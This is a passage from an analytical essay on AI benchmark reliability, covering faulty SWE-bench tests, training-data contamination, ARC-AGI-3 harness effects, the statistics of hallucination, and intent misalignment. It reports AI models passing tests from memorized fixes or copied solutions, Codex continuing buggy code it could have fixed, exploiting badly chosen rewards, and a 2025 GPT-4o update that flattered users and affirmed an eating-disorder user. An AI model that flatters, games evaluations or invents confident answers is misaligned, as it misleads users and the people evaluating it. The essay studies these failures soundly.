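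OpenAI calls such tests too narrow. Tests can also be too wide, meaning they cover work the task didn't ask for. For example, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that a function for solving *xⁿ* = *a* in modular arithmetic missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of the modulus. The programmer who fixed this dealt with two other reports at the same time, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests because they hadn't addressed the other two.

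In both cases the description and the tests specify different behavior, and the score depends on the tests, which the model can't see.

### From 138 problems to 500

OpenAI had tried to remove such problems when it made the benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older set, and the company kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. It picked the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged.

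OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, which is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. Based on OpenAI's percentages, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. Tests that reject correct answers are most likely to be found among those problems. The 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because nobody audited the other 362 problems in this exercise. Because o3 passed those consistently, their tests must accept some solutions. But the tests could still be too lenient, or o3 could have remembered the original fix.

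If the 82 problems were impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so faulty tests could account for most of its failures. However, 83.6% isn't a strict ceiling, because a model may pass a faulty test by chance, for example by choosing the name `get_annotation`.

OpenAI made the benchmark, chose the problems to audit and organized the reviewers. It also sells models whose failures the audit partly excuses, and it reports no outside check. Readers can easily verify the pylint and SymPy examples, because the code and tests are public, but they have to trust OpenAI for the total.

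### Audits of other benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers formed a first opinion on their own but could consult the filter's analysis before choosing a label, so the two reviews weren't fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter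 had passed.

"Broken" has a wider meaning here than in the February audit, because it includes tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If only 531 tasks were sound, as the agents' review implies, the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks on the first count and 69 on the second, so the model must also have passed tasks whose main fault was an overly strict test or a vague or misleading description. It may have guessed what the tests required or already known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial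 Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Mathematics benchmarks don't need hidden tests, but their questions or answer keys can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that the research organization Epoch AI developed and maintains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a notice of 11 May 2026, said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a full review by people. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The share may have risen from a third to 42% because the reviewers found errors the AI had missed, or because they also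 corrected less serious ones.

Epoch corrected 12 of the hardest tier's original 50 problems and removed another seven. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, someone who solved every problem would have scored 62%. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier.

Scores rose after the correction but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's repost of Epoch's announcements. We would expect this if the bad problems had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. In that case, the old scores were still useful for comparing models but understated how much mathematics the models could do. As in OpenAI's first audit, the benchmark's developer did the checking. OpenAI also supports the FrontierMath project, so the project is not fully independent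 of the companies whose models it tests.

Stanford HAI reports the share of invalid questions in nine older tests, which ranges from 2% in MMLU Math, a set of mathematics questions, to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The figures come from Truong and colleagues (2025), who looked for suspicious patterns in models' answers, such as strong models missing a question that weak ones get right, and sent the suspect questions to experts.

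These rates probably cover only the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, not the whole benchmark. The axis of Stanford HAI's chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally refers to the share of those 50 questions that prove to be bad. The text also puts the method's best precision at 84%, and 84% of 50 is 42, so the figure for GSM8K may be 42 questions rather than 42%. GSM8K's test has 1,319 questions, so 42 bad ones would be about 3% of it. They would still matter to developers whose models score above 95%, but they wouldn't make the test worthless.

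### Passing without the ability

GPT-5.2 passed 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for this problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

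Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes material from a test or about its answers. This is hard to avoid when the problems come from public code that developers also use for training. GPT-4's memorization of cause-and-effect questions was an earlier example.

To find out how widely models had memorized the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 was given the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out anything the other model had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change from a fragment of one description. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced a fix, including its line numbers, from only the problem's identification number. A good programmer who had read the bug report could work out that fix, which replaces one symbol in a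 rule for usernames, but nobody could work out the line numbers from an identification number.

GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for leaks, and people read the strongest examples. The experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI doesn't say how many, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may not have used it to solve the problem. OpenAI also reports that models did better on problems they had been trained on, but gives no figures.

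Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A good programmer can pass a test that accepts any correct solution without having seen the problem, but memory is a big advantage if the test accepts only a function called `get_annotation`. A new model could therefore score higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified because it remembers more of the history of Django and pylint, even if it programs no better. We also cannot assume that false passes and false failures cancel out, since they affect different problems and favour different models.

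Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is attempting a task would help here. An evaluator could change a program so that the original fix no longer works, then see whether the model writes a new fix or supplies the old one. New problems are another safeguard, provided someone checks them. OpenAI's search found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix from it, but five months later the company found that the tasks had too many other faults.

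Keeping the questions private gives some protection. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set and bars the companies from keeping the data. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time because they pass through the companies' servers. It therefore releases a new benchmark roughly every year and watches for changes in the gap between models' scores on public and semi-private tasks.

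### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has very different scores with two harnesses on the same semi-private test of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize gives both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so it isn't just the share of games completed.

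| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software has to resend whatever the model should take into account. With the standard harness, Astra could write notes and choose which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation to make room for more.

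OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and some brief notes. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older context instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

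Astra's results fit this explanation. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score, and even the run with no reasoning scored 34 points higher than the best run with the standard harness. Runs with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize. With the standard harness, more reasoning usually helped, but Astra did better with none than with a little. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which are kept. The result may also be partly due to chance, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. OpenAI advertises the highest of the six Provider Adapter scores, but the differences among them could be due to chance too.

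### What each side claims

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. A footnote says that the company's harness changes two settings to match real-world use and doesn't specifically target the benchmark. But the announcement's table compares Astra's 99.9% on the company's harness with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had earlier printed the unfair comparison with Sol, and says that the fair one is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

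ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and says a future system of this kind should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It doesn't claim that Astra is such a system, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

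Elaborate harnesses warrant caution. In an earlier test reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The 97.1% was mostly due to the people who built the harness. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategy for any game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, drew the same distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that this might make scores harder to compare across companies.

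### Judging the model or the system

The 99.9% score is strong evidence that Astra's weights can support learning these games. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success under some conditions, and here Astra had access to its own earlier work but was not given a solution. The 62.7% score is compatible with this and shows that the ability depends heavily on memory, which matters to a customer whose software discards the model's reasoning. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex, where OpenAI normally has both settings on, can expect something closer to the higher score.

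A model needs software to carry information from one move of a game to the next, so even the standard harness doesn't test the model alone. ARC Prize chose to discard the model's reasoning, which is as much a design choice as keeping it. This choice has the advantage of being the same for everyone, and it also tests a real ability, selecting what to write down.

Comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5 as complete systems is harder. Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the standard harness, so it is comparable only to Astra's 62.7%. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that let Opus 5 clear every level, but we can't infer from this how many actions it took. Astra's lead may be much smaller when each model has the best software available, but we can't determine how small from these results.

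Neither harness reproduces the conditions for human testers, who remembered their own reasoning but had no written notes. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median player among those who completed each level. This excludes everyone who got stuck, so the baseline is better than ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

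Astra's lower score isn't evidence of a malfunction either. The same weights did much worse in one deployment than in another, but the standard harness worked as ARC Prize intended. Whether the score understates Astra's ability depends on why its notes weren't enough. ARC Prize could test this by instructing the model, in the standard harness, to write down its plans and what it has learned about the rules. If the score then rose to nearly 99%, Astra would have been able to manage with notes but failed to do so. If the score stayed near 63%, the notes would be a poor substitute for the reasoning that the harness discards.

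## Whether confident false statements are malfunctions

In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example.

Researchers call a plausible false statement a hallucination, and newer models still produce them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of their argument that appeared in *Nature*. In November 2025, they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Each chatbot invented a different answer, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of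 Great Britain.

All three explanations seem to fit the birthday example. DeepSeek-V3 apparently didn't know the date, which is a lack of competence. It also gave a date after being told not to guess, which looks like a malfunction. There may be a mismatch with the task too, because most benchmarks give a model zero for admitting ignorance, just as they do for a wrong answer, and this scoring may have taught models to guess.

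### How often models invent answers

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

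The site also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Fable's is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%, although fewer than a quarter of its responses were false. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and the best net score, 54, which works out at about 59% correct and 5% wrong. For every hundred questions, Carbon gave about 9 fewer correct answers than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

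Models differ even more when the right response is always to decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 bacterial species that don't exist. The prompt allowed them to answer "NA" for a species they didn't know. Overall, they made up a classification 33.6% of the time, with rates from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The larger GPT-5 did so 2.5% of the time. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score, so these figures measure restraint rather than knowledge of bacteria.

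### Why predicting text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which is trained only to predict text, should produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. They do this by relating generation to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

In this easier task, half of the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. If there are |E| plausible false statements, we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The main inequality is then:

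err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err_iiv is how often it misclassifies statements in the easier task ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of real text.

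The inequality holds for any language model trained on error-free text if the set of plausible statements is finite. But it gives a useful lower bound only if false statements greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above it adds at least 1/|E| to the generation error, since the model gives it at least that probability. It adds at most half as much to the judging error, because half of the test is divided equally among the false statements. Below the threshold, the judge wrongly rejects valid statements. A well-calibrated model gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

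When the statements are answers to questions, |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| is the smallest number of wrong ones. For a birthday, |V| is 2, because both the right date and "I don't know" are valid, and |E| is 364. Suppose the real text always gives a date, and the model, having no information, gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right ones, and err_iiv is 50%. With δ at zero, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

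A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would predict text very badly. It would put all its probability on a response that never appears in the text, so δ would be 1 and the inequality would set no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues show that when δ isn't near zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower its training penalty, so training to predict text tends to make δ small.

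Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. If people answered "I don't know" to half the birthday questions, a calibrated model would give that answer half the time and guess the other half.

### Facts that appear only once

A base model has to guess more often when its training text leaves out more facts. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method Alan Turing devised. In this method, the chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

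Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Fifty celebrities account for 800 of the mentions, and 200 other people have one each. The "singleton rate" is the share of mentions that belong to people mentioned only once, so it is 20% (200/1,000), even though those people make up 200 of the 250 in the text. This rate estimates the chance that the next birthday to come up will belong to someone the text never mentioned. The model may well have memorized the birthdays of the 200 people mentioned once.

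In a simplified setting, the floor on the error rate is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and *N* is the number of training examples. This holds with a probability of at least 99%. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the floor on the error rate is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples there is no floor, because the correction is larger than the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method comes close to the floor, with an error rate of at most 20.1% for 100 million examples. Their popular summary, that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear only once, leaves out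 the corrections.

The capitals of countries all appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero and the formula gives no minimum error rate above zero. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem doesn't predict that, because it gives only a minimum. The minimum also depends on what people ask. It is high for a genealogist who asks a base model about obscure people, and low or zero for someone who asks only about celebrities.

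### Why models go on guessing

These floors apply to calibrated base models, but developers train models further before selling them. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report showing that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the finished model was less so. A finished model could therefore fall below the floor by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because benchmarks reward guessing.

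Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, so the model should always guess, however poor its chances.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the evaluator wants answers only when the model is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a *t* of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is right with probability *p* then averages *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, points by answering. This is more than the zero points it gets for declining only when *p* is above 0.75. The table gives the average number of points for answering.

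| Chance of being right | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Errors cost 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Errors cost 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some factual errors.

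They propose telling the model the penalty for an error in each benchmark question. They call this an open rubric, and compare it to exams in which students know whether they will lose marks for guessing. They don't want to abolish these benchmarks or add more tests for hallucination, which few people would look at.

### What happens when errors cost something

A test of two OpenAI models shows how much the marking matters. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They first asked the questions without mentioning the marking, then told the models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess.

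| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models aren't told how answers are marked, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the added guesses were right, very close to the 10% in the birthday example.

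In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays would have failed this check because they were all different. The percentages below were calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

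| Model | Correct, wrong, no answer | The same with the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The safeguard removed more than half of the false answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also removed some correct answers from every model. GPT-5 lost about one correct answer for every four errors it avoided, and Gemini lost about one for every two. A developer that cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four.

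Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the safeguard. When a wrong answer cost one point, stating this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose.

The models still guessed too much. When a wrong answer lost 3 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. With that penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. This looks like a gap in competence, because the models could decline to answer but couldn't estimate their chance of being right well enough to do so at the right times.

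### Objections to the account

The proof that guessing is the better strategy applies to a test-taker trying to get the highest score, so it doesn't establish that benchmark scores made these models guess. Kalai and colleagues say developers effectively optimize for such scores when they choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't measure the effect, and their experiments changed the models' instructions, not their training. A better test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare how often each invents an answer to new questions.

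Blaming the benchmarks is also convenient for a developer. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, which decides what to reward in its own training regardless of what public leaderboards reward. GPT-5-mini is more cautious, which suggests that a developer can release such a model without the leaderboards changing.

The statistical half of the theory does not easily explain invented references. Authors publicize their work, so most titles should appear several times in the training text, and the singleton rate should be low. Yet models are notorious for making up books and articles. Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. This is consistent with the theorem, but it makes the theory as compatible with a high error rate for common facts as for rare ones.

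The proposed remedy also has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users seldom say how confident they want a chatbot to be, so a model that behaves well when a question includes a penalty may still guess when it doesn't. Sorting every response into correct, wrong or no answer also leaves out useful replies such as "probably in the 1960s, but check". Kalai and colleagues claim that with open rubrics the safeguard improves the score at every penalty, including zero. But at zero they replaced the safeguard with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never declines.

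Other researchers have argued that no training or marking could eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. But the program in the counterexample is far less useful than a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues also cite mathematical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So hallucination is avoidable in principle, but nobody has yet avoided it without making the model less useful.

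### Whether an invented birthday is a malfunction

DeepSeek-V3 failed in two ways when it gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday. It lacked the correct date, and it gave a date anyway. The first failure is a gap in knowledge, perhaps unavoidable if the date wasn't in the training text. The dispute is over whether the second failure is a malfunction.

von Csefalvay (2025), who works at the technology company HCLTech, argues in *Just noise in the neurons* that the model is "functioning as expected". Its code contains no mistake, the hardware is sound, and the training did what it should. This is right about individual copies. By Floridi and colleagues' definition, a deployment that invents birthdays no more often than other sound deployments of the same model isn't dysfunctional.

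But he also calls hallucinations a necessary feature of the architecture and a consequence of randomness. Randomness explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, but not why all three were wrong. If the software had always picked the most probable date, a model that hadn't learned the birthday would probably have given the same wrong one each time. The architecture doesn't make guessing necessary either, since GPT-5-mini declined to answer nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions.

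He also describes the model as simply wrong, as any statistical program sometimes is. This description fits a base model, whose errors the inequality predicts, better than it fits a finished chatbot. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain isn't at fault when it rains. But a forecaster who announces rain every time the chance is 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, and could correct this by giving the chance instead, without learning any more about the weather.

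A confident falsehood may therefore be a misfunction, which requires that a comparable type do the same job without the harmful side effect. It is more sensible to require only that a comparable model do much less harm, because no language model on the Artificial Analysis list has a hallucination rate of zero, and on a strict reading none of them would misfunction. By the looser standard, o4-mini misfunctions as a source of facts when compared with GPT-5-mini, because it gave 56 more wrong answers in every hundred and fewer than five more right ones. In a quiz with no penalty for errors, o4-mini would be the better choice because it gave more right answers.

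Claude Fable 5.1 is a harder case because it gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about two more wrong answers for each extra correct one. A programmer who can test every suggestion may gladly accept that trade-off, but a nurse looking up a dose should not. Whether the two models are comparable, and so whether Fable's extra errors are avoidable, depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

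The developer's specification could settle the matter, but it rarely quantifies how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking isn't enough to decide whether a model should make a guess that has a 10% chance of being right. Such a guess is worth making only if a wrong answer does less than a ninth as much harm as a correct one does good. DeepSeek-V3's case is simpler because the question asked for a date only if the model knew it, so guessing was a failure whether or not the date was correct.

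### The dispute over the word

Von Csefalvay traces the use of "hallucination" in computer science to *Hallucinating Faces*, a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade about software that enlarges pictures of faces and has to supply the missing detail. He objects to using the word for language models because a hallucination in people is a disorder of perception, and a language model perceives nothing. He also thinks the medical language reduces blame, because we tend to excuse people for what an illness made them do. He considers "confabulation", the usual alternative, no better, and would rather say that the model is wrong.

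The philosopher Hicks and colleagues hold that the output is indifferent to truth and that "hallucination" therefore misdescribes it. Von Csefalvay similarly writes that a model has no concept of truth and always does the same thing, which is to produce plausible text. This view explains why a false birthday looks the same as a true one. It also avoids the suggestion, made by the word "hallucination", that the model normally sees the facts and occasionally sees something else.

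The claim that models are indifferent to truth goes too far if it means that truth makes no difference to what they do. When GPT-5-mini chose to answer a SimpleQA question, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with roughly 9% for the guesses it withheld. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was correct. A defender of the indifference view could reply that training has taught the model to decline where its predictions are weak, without giving it any concern for truth. That may be so, but a user who wants fewer false statements only needs the model to decline in those cases.

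Replacing "hallucination" with "wrong" would lose a useful distinction. A chatbot that miscopies a date from a document is wrong, and so is one that makes up a birthday for someone it has no information about, but the second could have answered "I don't know". Researchers already separate statements that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training text or the outside world, although they call both "hallucinations". Some also use the term for any statement that neither the training text nor the prompt supports, even a true one. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly, its answer would have been a hallucination by that definition, but nearly every benchmark would have marked it correct.

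## Able models that flatter or cheat

DeepSeek-V3 couldn't have given Kalai's birthday if it had never learned the date. In other failures, the model can produce what the user wants but produces something else. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a definition for such cases when they tested Codex, an OpenAI model that completes unfinished programs. They call a model intent misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer output A, and it meets two conditions:

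- It is capable of giving A.
- It is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model that can't give the output the user wants is incompetent, not misaligned. Much like Harding and Sharadin, Chen and colleagues count a model as capable if a better prompt or a little further training brings out the behaviour. They also count it as capable if it can do another task that requires the behaviour.

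### Buggy examples and buggy completions

OpenAI trained Codex to continue code the way similar code usually continues. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted that it would follow buggy code with more buggy code, even when it could do better. They wrote 30 solutions, each with a subtle bug such as an off-by-one count. Then they gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three correct examples, three buggy ones or none.

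Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

The experiment supports the first condition fairly well, because the same model wrote better code after good examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the buggy examples might have made Codex unable to write good code, but they think this unlikely, since public code is full of such bugs. They didn't test the second condition, and instead assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognize the instruction to write correct code. The instruction had only a small effect, which doesn't settle whether that assumption is right.

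The disagreement over what the experiment showed is still useful, though Codex is long obsolete. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, summarized the paper in the Alignment Newsletter as a case of a model that "knows" how to do what we want but isn't "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that OpenAI had trained Codex to find the most probable continuation, so continuing buggy code with more buggy code was the intended behaviour. Shah replied that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what its developers had trained it for. He added that, by the reader's standard, nobody could call a system misaligned for exploiting a badly chosen reward, because it too would be doing what its training rewarded.

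Both men denied that Codex needs goals of its own for any of this. The reader's description is more useful for predicting what Codex will write, but Shah's standard is a better way to decide whether a programmer should be satisfied with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a *Bloomberg* report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them.

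OpenAI trains such updates partly by rewarding responses, using a combination of signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

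As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user presents a weak business plan. A candid response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user approval | Candid response | Flattering response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.770 | 0.630 |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 40% | 0.680 | 0.720 |

If two changes each add 15 percentage points to the weight of user approval, the candid response still ranks first after either change alone, but the flattering response ranks first after both.

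OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the reward. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI based its decision to launch on the users' reactions, and later said this was a mistake.

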